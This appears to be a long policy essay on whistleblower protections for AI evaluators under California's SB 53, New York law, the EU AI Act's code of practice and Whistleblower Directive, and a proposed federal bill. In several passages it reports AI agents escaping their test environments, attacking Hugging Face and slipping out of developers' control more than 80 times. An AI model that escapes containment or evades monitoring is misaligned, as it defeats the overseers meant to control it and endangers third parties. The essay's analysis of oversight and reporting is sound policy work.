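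She can also ask for an injunction while the case is pending. The judge must grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law. In deciding whether temporary relief is just, the judge must consider the chilling effect on other covered employees, even though they are not parties to the case. The company cannot suspend the order by appealing.

This could serve much the same purpose as the NRC's voluntary "holding period", in which a nuclear company keeps paying a worker until the dispute is settled. A judge could presumably order a developer to restore the evaluator's salary or her old role meanwhile, and the developer would have to obey. Unlike the holding period, though, this requires someone to bring a case first, and her colleagues can't petition merely because they have become afraid to speak.

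If she wins, the court may make the company pay her attorneys' fees, but it is less certain whether it can also award damages. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, complains that the act provides neither compensatory nor punitive damages and predicts litigation over what a worker can recover. LawAI assumes she would be entitled to damages. The act lists fees and injunctions but not damages. However, it also says its remedies add to those available under other California laws, which gives LawAI's reading some support. Until a court rules, an employee with millions of dollars in equity cannot be sure how much of it she could recover.

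### The penalty gap

Under California's SB 53, a large frontier developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish or transmit a required document, makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its safety framework, fails to report a critical safety incident, or fails to follow its own framework. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. It does not apply to retaliation against whistleblowers, which is covered separately in the Labor Code, and the act specifies no penalty for breaking those provisions.

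| Duty under SB 53 | Who owes it | Penalty named in the act |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Large frontier developers | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers only |
| Make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers only |
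| Do not retaliate against covered employees | All frontier developers | None |
| Run an anonymous internal channel | Large frontier developers | None |

Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for company lawyers, mentions the $1 million penalty under the heading "New whistleblower provisions", directly before it describes the ban on retaliation. A reader would naturally but mistakenly conclude that firing a whistleblower could cost $1 million.

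LawAI puts the penalty for retaliation at $10,000 per violation. The figure comes from California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, not from SB 53, which left that section unchanged. Section 1102.5 protects people who report violations of the law. If an employee reports a catastrophic danger that breaks no law, only SB 53's new section prohibits retaliation, so it is not clear that even the $10,000 penalty would apply.

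A large developer may owe $1 million for publishing a required document late, while firing the evaluator who pointed out that the document was false adds at most $10,000 in civil penalties, plus whatever she wins in her own suit. That suit could cost the developer more than either penalty if a court awards lost equity, but deterrence then depends on someone who has just lost her income bringing a suit.

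Legislators also weakened the bill late in its passage by cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removing contractors from the group it protects. The second change may do more to discourage speaking up because, as LawAI notes, frontier companies often hire contractors for safety evaluations and red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave). A contractor who works full-time for one company on a long contract might persuade a court that she is really an employee. The staff of an outside evaluation firm would have a weaker argument.

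### Reporting a broken promise

The act partly remedies the penalty gap. California already protects any employee who reports lawbreaking to a government agency or to someone at the company with authority to correct it, and violations of the transparency rules count as lawbreaking. An engineer who is not a covered employee is therefore protected if she reports that her employer concealed an incident past the 15-day deadline, misdescribed its safety practices, or departed from its published framework. If the attorney general proves what she reported, the company faces the $1 million penalty rather than the $10,000 one.

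So a whistleblower's best approach is often to report a broken promise instead of a danger, because she can then compare what the company published with what it did rather than predict a catastrophe. An evaluator is well placed to make that comparison. LawAI considers this ability to report compliance failures the act's major success. It notes that employees can for the first time correct their company's public statements about its safety framework, though only by telling the authorities.

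The same mechanism could also cover the workplace duty. A large developer's framework must describe its "internal governance practices". If a company promises there to answer every written safety objection within thirty days, and not to start the disputed test until it has answered, it would seem to owe up to $1 million each time it breaks that promise, even though no statute requires it to answer objections. This would be the closest California law comes to a license condition about staff concerns.

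But the company writes this condition itself, whereas a regulator would write the conditions of a license. Nobody can force a developer to include such a promise, and a developer can delete one it regrets as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the law's minimum requirement amounts to adopting "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and being honest about it.

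How much the plan must contain is still partly undecided. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment on implementing SB 53, counts the required level of detail among the early choices that will shape California's approach for years. It describes the law as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving government the means to verify their claims. On that view, a vague plan defeats the law's purpose, because a promise to take concerns seriously gives government little to verify. If a promise includes a deadline, an employee can tell when the company has missed it and report the breach.

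### Whether the protection is illusory

Critics argue that the act's protections are too narrow to rely on. Luskin calls the definition of a covered employee unprecedented and says that its many qualifications will make lawsuits expensive and slow, which could discourage people from speaking. LawAI observes that a risk of 49 deaths apparently would not qualify, and neither would hundreds of deaths spread over several incidents. A cyberattack that a human directs the model to carry out does not qualify either, however large it is. An employee has to judge all of this before speaking, about a technology whose risks are new and hard to quantify, and she risks her career if she is wrong.

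In January 2026, for example, OpenAI fired a safety executive who had raised child-safety concerns. Whatever the truth about her dismissal, those concerns do not obviously fit any of the forms of catastrophic risk, so California law would have offered her little protection unless she was reporting a legal violation.

The act protects covered employees who report a danger that has not materialized, provided it is specific and substantial. Luskin therefore overstates one point when she writes that concerns should not have to result in dramatic occurrences before the law protects the people who raise them. Covered employees are those responsible for the *risk* of incidents, and LawAI thinks this wording probably includes most staff whose work relates to AI safety. It also regards "reasonable cause to believe" as a standard that favors whistleblowers, because they can be wrong and still be protected.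 The legislature instructed courts to construe the act liberally.

On balance, the protection is real for someone who can point to a broken rule or framework, but weak for someone who only has a bad feeling about a test. The nuclear industry's workplace policy was meant to encourage the second person to speak up. A correct hunch is most useful early, before the person who has it could satisfy a court.

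### What attorneys general have done so far

No penalty under SB 53 appears to have become public by the start of December 2026. The first accusation came in February, when the Midas Project said OpenAI had broken its own safety commitments in releasing a new coding model (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI rejected the claim. The Midas Project replied that if the commitments were unclear, the company should have clarified them before the release. The attorney general's office said only that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws. The dispute shows how the indirect route could fail, because a developer that drafts its own rules can also argue about what it meant by them.

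When Bonta sued OpenAI nine months later, the caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cited California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance statute, not SB 53. He may have had good reasons to lead with the older laws, since the Hugging Face attack killed nobody and so might not count as a critical safety incident under SB 53. The older laws also offer more than a capped penalty. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, in addition to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation.

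Parts of the complaint bear directly on speaking up. Bonta blames the attack on an internal culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. He alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, and that it broke its own internal policies. He also quotes a warning by current and former OpenAI employees about irreversible loss of control. No court has tested these allegations. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit singles out one company over a problem that every major lab has identified, and that OpenAI has since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)).

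The investigation also gives some idea of how much an attorney general can find out without a licensing regime. The state says OpenAI disclosed to it more than 80 occasions on which the company had lost control of agents during testing. That is a lot to learn from a company that no agency routinely inspects, although IBTimes UK cautions that these are the company's own reports, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. But the state complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. An NRC inspector could have walked into the building and asked to see the records. Four months after the attack, Bonta had to sue partly over what he still did not know.

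To fill the gap, his office is encouraging "anyone with information relevant to this case" to come forward, the Los Angeles Times reported. An OpenAI employee with evidence of a legal violation would be protected if she did so, because she would be telling a law enforcement agency. A contractor with the same evidence would not have that protection under either SB 53 or the general law.

Attorneys general can also write letters, as the NRC does. In January 2026 Bonta sent xAI a public cease-and-desist letter about sexual images people had made with its model, Grok, without the subjects' consent (California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026)). He could send a similar letter to a developer whose staff seem afraid. Unlike the House Democrats who wrote to OpenAI, he could follow a poor answer with a subpoena. He would still need some legal violation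 to investigate, and fear among staff is not itself a violation.

It is unclear whether Bonta's office has the staff for this. He said in February that it was "beefing up" its expertise through an AI oversight and accountability program, according to The Star's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). LawAI argues that the office will need specialists who can evaluate a report of catastrophic risk. Employees will not be reassured if the lawyer who reads their report cannot tell whether it is serious.

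From January 1, 2027, the attorney general must also publish an annual report on the disclosures from covered employees that he has reviewed. The report will contain only anonymized and aggregated information, and the disclosures are exempt from California's public records law. Such totals mean little without the comparison that the NRC proposed in 1997, between allegations to the regulator and concerns raised inside the company. California won't collect the internal figures, because internal reports go to the companies' officers and directors. A short amendment would fill this gap by requiring large developers to tell the attorney general how many internal reports they received and how long they took to resolve them.

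### New York and Connecticut

New York's existing whistleblower law avoids two of the main defects in California's. LawAI notes that it protects contractors, and that it covers reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety even if no law has been broken. Harm to a single person can be enough. A contract red-teamer in New York who found that a model readily gave someone a workable plan to poison a neighbor could report it and be protected. A contractor doing the same work in California would not count as an employee, and one victim is far below the law's threshold of fifty.

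The evaluator with the doubtful test setup would also be better off there, though not safe. She would have to show that she reasonably believed the gap in the network posed a specific danger to the public. That is easier than predicting a catastrophe, and it has become easier since the Hugging Face attack.

New York's RAISE Act will add specific duties for developers from January. Ziosi and colleagues describe the state's framework as inspired by SB 53, and Illinois has adopted a similar one, with audits to follow. Each transparency duty a state creates gives employees another kind of violation they can report, so the RAISE Act should widen what New Yorkers can safely disclose even where it doesn't change the whistleblower law. New York's attorney general has also publicly called on AI insiders to report what they know. Such an invitation takes little effort, and an employee who is unsure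 where to go learns from it that somebody will read her message.

Connecticut's rules on internal reporting and whistleblowers also matter because California's whistleblower law covers only people whose employment contracts fall under California law. A researcher who works remotely from another state for a San Francisco company may have to rely on the law of the state where she works. As more states pass such laws, fewer employees will be left unprotected. But an employee has to know which state's law governs her contract before she can know whether a conversation is protected, and most people will not hire a lawyer to find out before they email their manager.

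New York's broader law would be a good model for California, where OpenAI is based. Two people at the same company with the same worry can now have quite different protection.

### Court orders in place of confirmatory orders

A court-approved settlement is the nearest substitute for an NRC confirmatory order. If OpenAI agreed in a settlement with California to survey its evaluation team twice a year, the court could hold it in contempt for not running the survey.

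California's suit is currently the most likely source of such terms. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that Bonta wants an order directing the company to stop violating the law and to develop and test its models safely. The reported demands don't cover staff who object. But since Bonta attributes the attack to the company's culture, he could reasonably seek settlement terms that address that culture, such as an independent employee concerns program or written answers to safety objections.

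The Unfair Competition Law may also offer a way around SB 53's penalty gap. It covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and illegal retaliation presumably counts as unlawful. An attorney general could then seek an injunction against a developer that punishes whistleblowers, without waiting for one to sue. The penalty of $2,500 per violation would be trivial, but the injunction could include the same remedies that the NRC obtains by bargaining.

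OpenAI has some reason to bargain. At least eight states had already sued it over harm to ChatGPT users when California filed its suit, according to the Associated Press, and Reuters reports that several attorneys general are investigating the breaches tied to its models. A settlement would cap its losses and spare it from handing over internal documents in litigation. Its motive is weaker than a nuclear company's, because OpenAI can keep operating during litigation, which good lawyers can prolong for years.

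Florida has asked for a much stronger order, one that would bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards. If a court granted it, OpenAI would need something close to a license, with a judge in place of the regulator. For each new generation of models, the judge would have to decide which safeguards were good enough, relying on experts hired by the two sides. A private coalition is also seeking an injunction, against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX together, under California's Unfair Competition Law (Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026)). Suing the companies together avoids binding one while its rivals carry on, but a single trial court would have to settle a question about a whole industry that legislators have been arguing over for years.

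Attorneys general have obtained binding safety commitments from OpenAI once before. In 2025 the company needed California and Delaware to clear its restructuring, and both states attached conditions. One was an internal committee that reviews the safety and security of each model, according to *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), an article in the trade newsletter Shopifreaks that relays a POLITICO report. This is probably the closest an AI developer has come to a confirmatory order. The states had leverage because OpenAI needed a clearance it could not get elsewhere, which makes the episode more like licensing than ordinary enforcement. It would be hard to repeat with Google or Meta, which have no such restructuring to clear.

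The agreement also did not prevent OpenAI's agents from attacking Hugging Face less than a year later, and Bonta was then investigating a company whose safety arrangements he had helped to negotiate. The committee that reviews models can act only on the information it receives, and it is not publicly known whether the two employees' warnings about monitoring reached it.

Federal Trade Commission settlements usually try to solve that problem with an outside assessor. Under an order that became final in 2012, Facebook had to obtain independent assessments of its privacy program every two years for twenty years. In 2019 the commission accused the company of violating the order, and Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and accept a new order with closer oversight. The first order gave the commission the grounds to obtain the second. But the assessments were already under way when, according to the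 commission, the violations took place.

An assessor of a speak-up settlement could fail in the same way by reading the company's policy, confirming that the reporting channel exists, and counting reports. To learn anything about the evaluator's colleagues, the assessor would have to interview them without their managers present, and the signed settlement would have to guarantee that access.

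## The case for the EU AI Act and its code of practice

A European code of practice for AI developers treats staff's answers to anonymous surveys as a sign of how well a company manages risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all signed it. The code is based on the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models, has had the power to enforce the act against their developers since August 2, 2026.

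An EU directive protects workers who report breaches of the act, and the code covers how the company as a whole treats objections, so the regulator can take an interest before anyone has lost a job. The Commission can also take a model off the European market, even though the developer needed no license to release it there. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that when a journalist asked in September about the incidents with OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". A developer therefore risks its European sales if it ignores the Commission, but mostly bad press if it ignores twenty members of Congress.

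Still, a long legal chain connects a frightened evaluator to a market ban, and she probably works in California, under an American contract.

### From Article 55 to the staff survey

Article 55 of the act covers "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", roughly the most capable models on the European market. The law presumes that a model belongs to this group if its developer used more than 10^25 computing operations to train it, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer has four duties, none of which mentions staff. It must evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and give the model and its physical infrastructure adequate cybersecurity.

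The article also doesn't explain how to do any of this, so the Commission had independent experts write a code of practice, which it published on July 10, 2025. Under the article's second paragraph (reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 55*), providers "may rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance until a European technical standard is ready. The article uses the phrase "presumption of conformity" only for the future technical standards, although CSET (2025), a research center at Georgetown University, uses it to describe the benefit to the code's signatories. Signatories get a valuable, officially recognized way to argue that they comply, but the regulator doesn't have to agree.

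The code's Safety and Security chapter applies only to the most advanced models. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the text. The part on staff is Measure 8.3, "Promotion of a healthy risk culture". It makes a commitment and then lists seven "examples of indicators", five of which concern speaking up.

| Wording in Measure 8.3 | Status | What it would mean for the evaluator with the doubtful test setup |
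|---|---|---|
| Signatories "will promote a healthy risk culture" | Commitment | Her company has to do something about its culture, and chooses what |
| "allowing clear communication and challenge of decisions concerning systemic risk" | Example | She could contest the setup openly |
| "anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns about systemic risks" | Example | Her silent colleagues would show up in the results |
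| "internal reporting channels are actively used and reports are acted upon appropriately" | Example | Somebody would look into the network access |
| "annually informing workers of the Signatory's whistleblower protection policy" | Example | She would know the rules before she needed them |
| "not retaliating in any form" against people who inform "competent authorities" about systemic risks | Example | It would protect her if she went to a regulator, but not if she only told her manager |

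The commitment also requires signatories to take "appropriate measures" so that the people responsible for managing systemic risk take "a reasoned and balanced approach" to it. The specific measures are only examples, joined by "and/or", so a company can adopt some and skip others. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) therefore overstates the requirement when it says signatories must ensure "protections for whistleblowers".

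The drafters could have been firmer, as they were elsewhere in the same commitment. Under Measure 8.1, on who in the company is responsible for risk, a company with all the listed arrangements is presumed to comply. Measure 8.3 has no such presumption. Neither retaliating nor meeting all seven indicators automatically determines whether a company has complied with the code.

The survey indicator is still remarkable because it concerns what staff feel able to do, while most whistleblowing rules concern whether a policy or hotline exists. The EU has put in writing, though only as an example in a voluntary document, the kind of workplace standard that the NRC proposed in 1997 and dropped.

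### What happens when a signatory breaks the measure

The AI Office cannot fine a company solely for breaking Measure 8.3, because the code is voluntary. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the Office may demand the information it needs to verify compliance with Articles 53 and 55 of the act. Article 53 covers documentation and copyright, so any enforcement over staff concerns has to rely on Article 55.

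Suppose a signatory surveys its evaluation team, learns that half of them are afraid to object, and does nothing. The AI Office could ask for the results. Signatories agree to keep track of the "processes, measures, and key decisions" in their management of systemic risk and to produce them on request, although a company might dispute that this includes a staff survey. After reading the survey, the Office could decide that the company can no longer rely on the code to prove compliance on this point. The company would then have to show in some other way that it satisfies Article 55.

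To order changes or impose a fine, the Office would also have to establish that the company failed in one of the four duties. It might argue that a risk went unmitigated because the people who noticed it kept quiet or were ignored. If the Office decided that OpenAI had failed to assess the risk of an escape, the emails in which the two employees warned about monitoring would be strong evidence that the company knew enough to consider that risk.

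This resembles the NRC's option to cite a reactor company for faults it left uncorrected. The code's rules on serious incidents make the approach more practical. A signatory must send the AI Office an initial report within five days of learning that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. Its final report, due within 60 days of resolving the incident, must include a root cause analysis covering "any failures or circumventions of systemic risk mitigations". A developer that left an ignored staff warning out of that analysis would risk exposure if the employee who wrote the warning could also write to the AI Office.

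But all of this is much easier after an incident. If a team has stopped raising concerns but nothing has gone wrong yet, the Office has little to charge the company with. It could still ask questions, and the company might fix the problem to avoid more of them.

The AI Office's questions would probably also stay private. The act requires the Commission to keep information it obtains under Article 55 confidential, and CSET criticizes the code for letting signatories publish only summaries of their safety frameworks and reports, and only under limited conditions. Staff at a nuclear plant can read a chilling-effect letter and judge the company's answer, but an AI evaluator might never learn that the AI Office had asked why colleagues had stopped raising concerns.

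### Who has signed

As of September 2026, the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to prove compliance on transparency and copyright in other ways, but it has made the same commitment on risk culture as OpenAI.

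Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the code, but the act still binds it. Under Article 55, a provider outside the code must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. Meta therefore has to show that it manages systemic risk adequately, but it has never agreed that this requires a healthy risk culture. The Commission could decide that no company manages risk adequately if its own experts are afraid to speak, and CSET expects the code to indicate the rigor that regulators will want from everyone. Meta could correctly reply that Article 55 does not mention culture.

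The same freedom limits how much pressure the AI Office can put on signatories. If it treated every weak survey as grounds for an inquiry, companies might choose to stay outside the code, as Meta has. The list has already become shorter, since the European Commission showed 28 full signatories in April, though no leading developer has dropped off it. But a company outside the code has to make its own case that it complies and persuade the Commission to accept it.

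### The powers and how Brussels has used them

The AI Office can request documents, run its own evaluations of a model, demand corrective steps and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). It can also restrict a model's access to the market, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies once turnover passes €500 million. How much such a fine would influence a developer's decisions depends on how likely the developer thinks it is.

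Edwin Weijdema, a technology executive at the data-protection company Veeam, expects corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year. In Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), he argues that an order to stop using a system until the company can prove compliance could hurt more than a one-time penalty. Such an order would bring the EU closest to a licensing regime, because the company would have to satisfy the regulator before resuming, as a reactor owner must after a suspension. But a suspended reactor shuts down completely, whereas the order would stop sales only in Europe, so the developer could go on training the model in California and selling it in Texas.

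Developers have until August 2, 2027 to bring models they released before August 2, 2025 into compliance with the Act.

So far the AI Office has requested information from companies. Mätzler, who represents providers in dealings with the Office, dates the first requests to August 24 in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, while Mondaq dates them to August 29. One set went to developers of advanced models and concerned security, evaluation by outside experts, and monitoring of models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. The letters were titled "Simple request for information", which in EU practice puts less pressure on the recipient than a request the Commission makes by formal decision. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told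 Diário de Notícias that all the companies had answered (*Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*).

On November 6 the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the incidents in which their agents had escaped from tests. It asked how many incidents there were, which ones affected Europe, which models caused them, and what the companies had changed since. The companies had reported incidents, as the law requires, but Virkkunen said the Commission still lacked the full picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026).

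That is a good argument for protecting people who speak up. If executives don't know what their agents are doing, a formal request to them won't uncover it, but an evaluator who reads the logs might know. But none of the questions Virkkunen described is about staff. The AI Office could easily ask each signatory for its latest survey of whether employees feel free to raise concerns, and for a count of the internal reports it has received and answered.

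The Office has not publicly found a breach or imposed a penalty. Virkkunen told ECO that information requests always come first and that investigations were possible. An open letter described in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) urges EU leaders to go on to evaluations and, if necessary, to market removal and fines. Its signatories, who include members of the European Parliament and the AI researcher Stuart Russell, also complain that the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and they want the EU to build the capacity to check. The complaint applies especially to risk culture, because evaluating a model can show that it is able to break out of a test but not that three people knew and said nothing.

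### Whether the act covers tests at all

The evaluator was worried about a test, and the act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that legal experts therefore doubt the act applies to this summer's incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats the question of whether it applies as the first test of the new powers. If the experts are right, the EU can supervise a model after its release but not in the months before, when an evaluator's objection would be most useful.

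A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* says the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that the act applies if a model escapes from the test and affects the EU market, as happened at Hugging Face. On this reading, the evaluator's employer could ignore her without violating the act until the model escaped.

Article 55 gives the Commission some room to go further, because it requires providers to mitigate systemic risks that may stem from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of their models. Signatories to the code also recognize that they should manage risk during development, including before release. A signatory would look inconsistent if it argued that the AI Office had no authority over its testing. It might still win, because the code cannot extend the act and a court would have to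 read Article 55 together with the exemption, which no court has yet done.

### The Whistleblower Directive

A 2019 EU directive protects individuals who report breaches of EU law. Article 87 of the AI Act, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87* reproduces in full, applies that directive to breaches of the act. This protection began on August 2, 2026. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the Commission warned that earlier reports of AI Act breaches would not automatically be protected, though some might have been if they concerned areas the directive already covered, such as product safety or data protection.

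The Directive is more generous than SB 53 in most respects. Koivula and Koch, whose guide for potential whistleblowers appears on the Future of Life Institute's website, say it protects employees, contractors, subcontractors, job applicants and former workers, as well as colleagues who might suffer for helping. A red-teamer at an outside testing firm, whom California's legislature left out, could therefore qualify. She needs reasonable cause to believe that her information is true and shows a breach, but she does not have to foresee fifty casualties. As an example of a protected report, Koivula and Koch describe an employee who reveals that a model with systemic risk has inadequate cybersecurity, which is similar to the evaluator's complaint about network access.

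A worker may choose among several channels:

- Companies with 50 or more workers must run an internal channel, acknowledge each report within seven days, and give feedback within three months, where SB 53 requires monthly updates.
- National authorities must run external channels and respond within three months, or six in unusual cases. The worker can go to them first, without trying her employer.
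- She can go public if those channels have failed to act, or if she reasonably believes that there is an imminent danger to the public or that reporting to the authorities would expose her to reprisals.

The last option goes further than SB 53. But private conversations with outside researchers, like those OpenAI suspected before the three firings, don't seem to fit any of these channels.

If the employer then acts against the worker, it must prove that its reasons had nothing to do with the report. A transfer of duties can count as retaliation even at the same pay, so the evaluator's move to another project would be open to scrutiny. The dated memo would still clear her company. A worker who wins gets reinstatement and full back pay, and in some countries additional damages.

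The Directive leaves it to member states to set the penalties for retaliation, so long as they are effective, proportionate and dissuasive. The AI Act's 3 percent fine punishes developers for breaching their duties, not for firing the person who reported the breach. California's law has much the same gap.

Countries differ in more than their penalties, because each implements a directive through its own law. By July 2025 every member state had passed one, but the Commission had found shortcomings in several, including in the protection against retaliation. Koivula and Koch warned that some countries might also be slow to add the AI Act to their lists. When they wrote, Ireland had not yet named an authority to receive reports about AI, although OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have offices there.

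### The AI Office's own reporting tool

The experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter named whistleblower protection as one of the gaps their code could not fill, and asked the AI Office to open its own reporting channel. The office did so in November 2025, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act* (2025). Anyone with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose models can use the channel, in any EU language and without giving a name. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* describes a secure inbox where they can follow the case and answer questions while remaining anonymous.

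The AI Office promises to confirm receipt of a report within seven working days, to say within fourteen whether it falls within the Office's powers, and to describe its follow-up within three months, or six in exceptional cases. An employee whose own managers don't reply would therefore still get a reply from the Office. The Office will also have specialists who can understand her report, which is not yet certain for a state attorney general. The same drafters thought that the Office's AI safety unit should grow to 100 people.

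The evaluator has to pick the right form, because the Office also runs a general complaints tool that requires identification and excludes the duties on general-purpose models. If she used that one by mistake, she would reveal her name and her complaint would not proceed.

Koivula and Koch expected employees to get stronger legal protection by reporting to national authorities than by reporting directly to the AI Office, since national authorities can pass a case on. An employee therefore has to choose between the AI Office, which can act against the developer and keep her anonymous, and a national authority, which may be better placed to protect her but know little about AI. On a small team, her anonymity may be no safer than it is under SB 53.

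### Whom the Directive protects in California

The obvious objection to the European route is that it protects the wrong people, since most employees of the leading American developers work in the United States. Much of this objection is correct for the Directive, which Koivula and Koch explain applies only when EU law governs the professional relationship. Whatever her citizenship, a worker is covered if she works in the EU, even under an American contract, or if she works elsewhere under an EU employment contract.

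An OpenAI engineer in Dublin can rely on the Directive, and so can an Irish employee on assignment in San Francisco who has kept her Irish contract. A colleague hired in San Francisco on a California contract cannot, even if she saw the same fault in the same test. If both report it and the company fires them, the employee with the Irish contract can go to an Irish tribunal, but her colleague has to rely on whatever protection SB 53 gives her.

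The objection defeats most of the EU's protection for individuals, but the company's duties don't depend on where its staff work. Article 55 binds a provider that puts its model on the European market, and the risks it must manage arise largely where it builds the model. The code's measure on risk culture also refers to the signatory's staff without singling out its European offices. CSET points out that developers are unlikely to train a separate model for Europe, given the cost. If Anthropic has to show the AI Office that its evaluators are comfortable raising concerns, a survey of its European employees alone would prove very little, because the relevant evaluators may all be in San Francisco.

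The developer could escape that hold by keeping its most powerful models out of Europe or using them only inside the company. Koivula and Koch think it is already unclear whether the Directive protects reports about risks that arise solely from internal use.

An evaluator in San Francisco can still write to the AI Office, whose description of the tool requires only a professional connection to the provider. The Directive would not protect her, and SB 53 would not help much either, because a European regulator is not among the authorities it lists. She would be safer taking the same facts to California's attorney general. If her company fired her for writing to Brussels, the code would not get her job back, but the AI Office could count the firing as evidence against the company's risk culture, because the code's example on retaliation refers to "any person" who informs the authorities, without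 specifying where that person works.

A revision of the code could make this more useful. The drafting chairs recommended reviewing the code about every two years, which would put the first review in mid-2027. Changing only a few lines would turn the ban on retaliation and the anonymous survey from examples into commitments. Both would then cover signatories' staff in San Francisco as well as Dublin, and a company that refused to sign the new version would have to explain to the AI Office how else it finds out about concerns its evaluators are afraid to raise.

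## The case for Labor Department complaints

The European directive does little for a researcher hired by an AI developer in San Francisco, and her rights under state law depend on which state's law governs her contract. A federal labor law would protect her wherever in the United States she works. Congress has already passed such laws for truck drivers, railroad workers, airline staff and nuclear reactor staff, among others. Under all of them, a worker who is punished for speaking up can complain to the Labor Department, where the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) investigates. Senators Chuck Grassley, a Republican, and Chris Coons, a Democrat, want to add AI workers through a bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act.

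The case for the bill is mostly practical. OSHA already investigates retaliation complaints under 25 federal laws, according to the law firm Conn Maciel Carey's *Proposed Changes to DOL's Administration of Whistleblower Protections*. The investigators, judges and rules of evidence are in place, and employers' lawyers know them. Congress would not have to create an AI agency first, or agree on which models are dangerous. A worker can file without paying a lawyer, and the government does the initial investigation. In a statement published by Senator Coons's office (2025), Grassley said that "too many people working in AI feel they're unable to speak up". The National Whistleblower Center's *Sunday Read* points out that AI safety staff lack the industry-specific protections that nuclear and airline safety staff have.

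Grassley's bill would also cover nearly any employer, since it applies to anyone engaged in commerce who pays a person for work. This would spare workers a dispute over whether the law covers their employer, which can defeat a complaint. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Administrative Review Board Decisions* (2026) summarizes the case of an anesthesiologist who reported safety concerns and complained of retaliation under the airline law. The anesthesiologist lost in July 2026 because neither the hospital nor the anesthesia practice was an air carrier or did safety-sensitive work for one, although the hospital's parent organization part-owned an air ambulance company. Under Grassley's bill, a worker also would not have to establish how much computing power her employer had used, as she must under SB 53.

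### One complaint from filing to appeal

Section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act provides this procedure for the nuclear industry. It would cover the mechanic from the earlier example, whose supervisor demoted him for reporting a falsified test.

The mechanic has 180 days to complain to OSHA, which then notifies his employer and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. An investigator first checks whether the complaint, if true, would show that the mechanic made a protected report, that his employer knew or suspected he had made it, that he was penalized, and that there is some reason, often the timing, to link the penalty to the report. If any of these is missing, OSHA dismisses the complaint without a full investigation. Otherwise the company gives its side, the mechanic may rebut it, and the investigator can interview managers and colleagues and read documents. OSHA sometimes offers mediation.

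The burdens of proof are the same as under SB 53. The mechanic must eventually show that his report contributed to the demotion, and the company then needs clear and convincing evidence that it would have demoted him anyway. In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), which arose under a financial whistleblower law with the same test, the Supreme Court held that a worker must prove that the report helped cause the employer's decision, but not that the employer acted with retaliatory intent.

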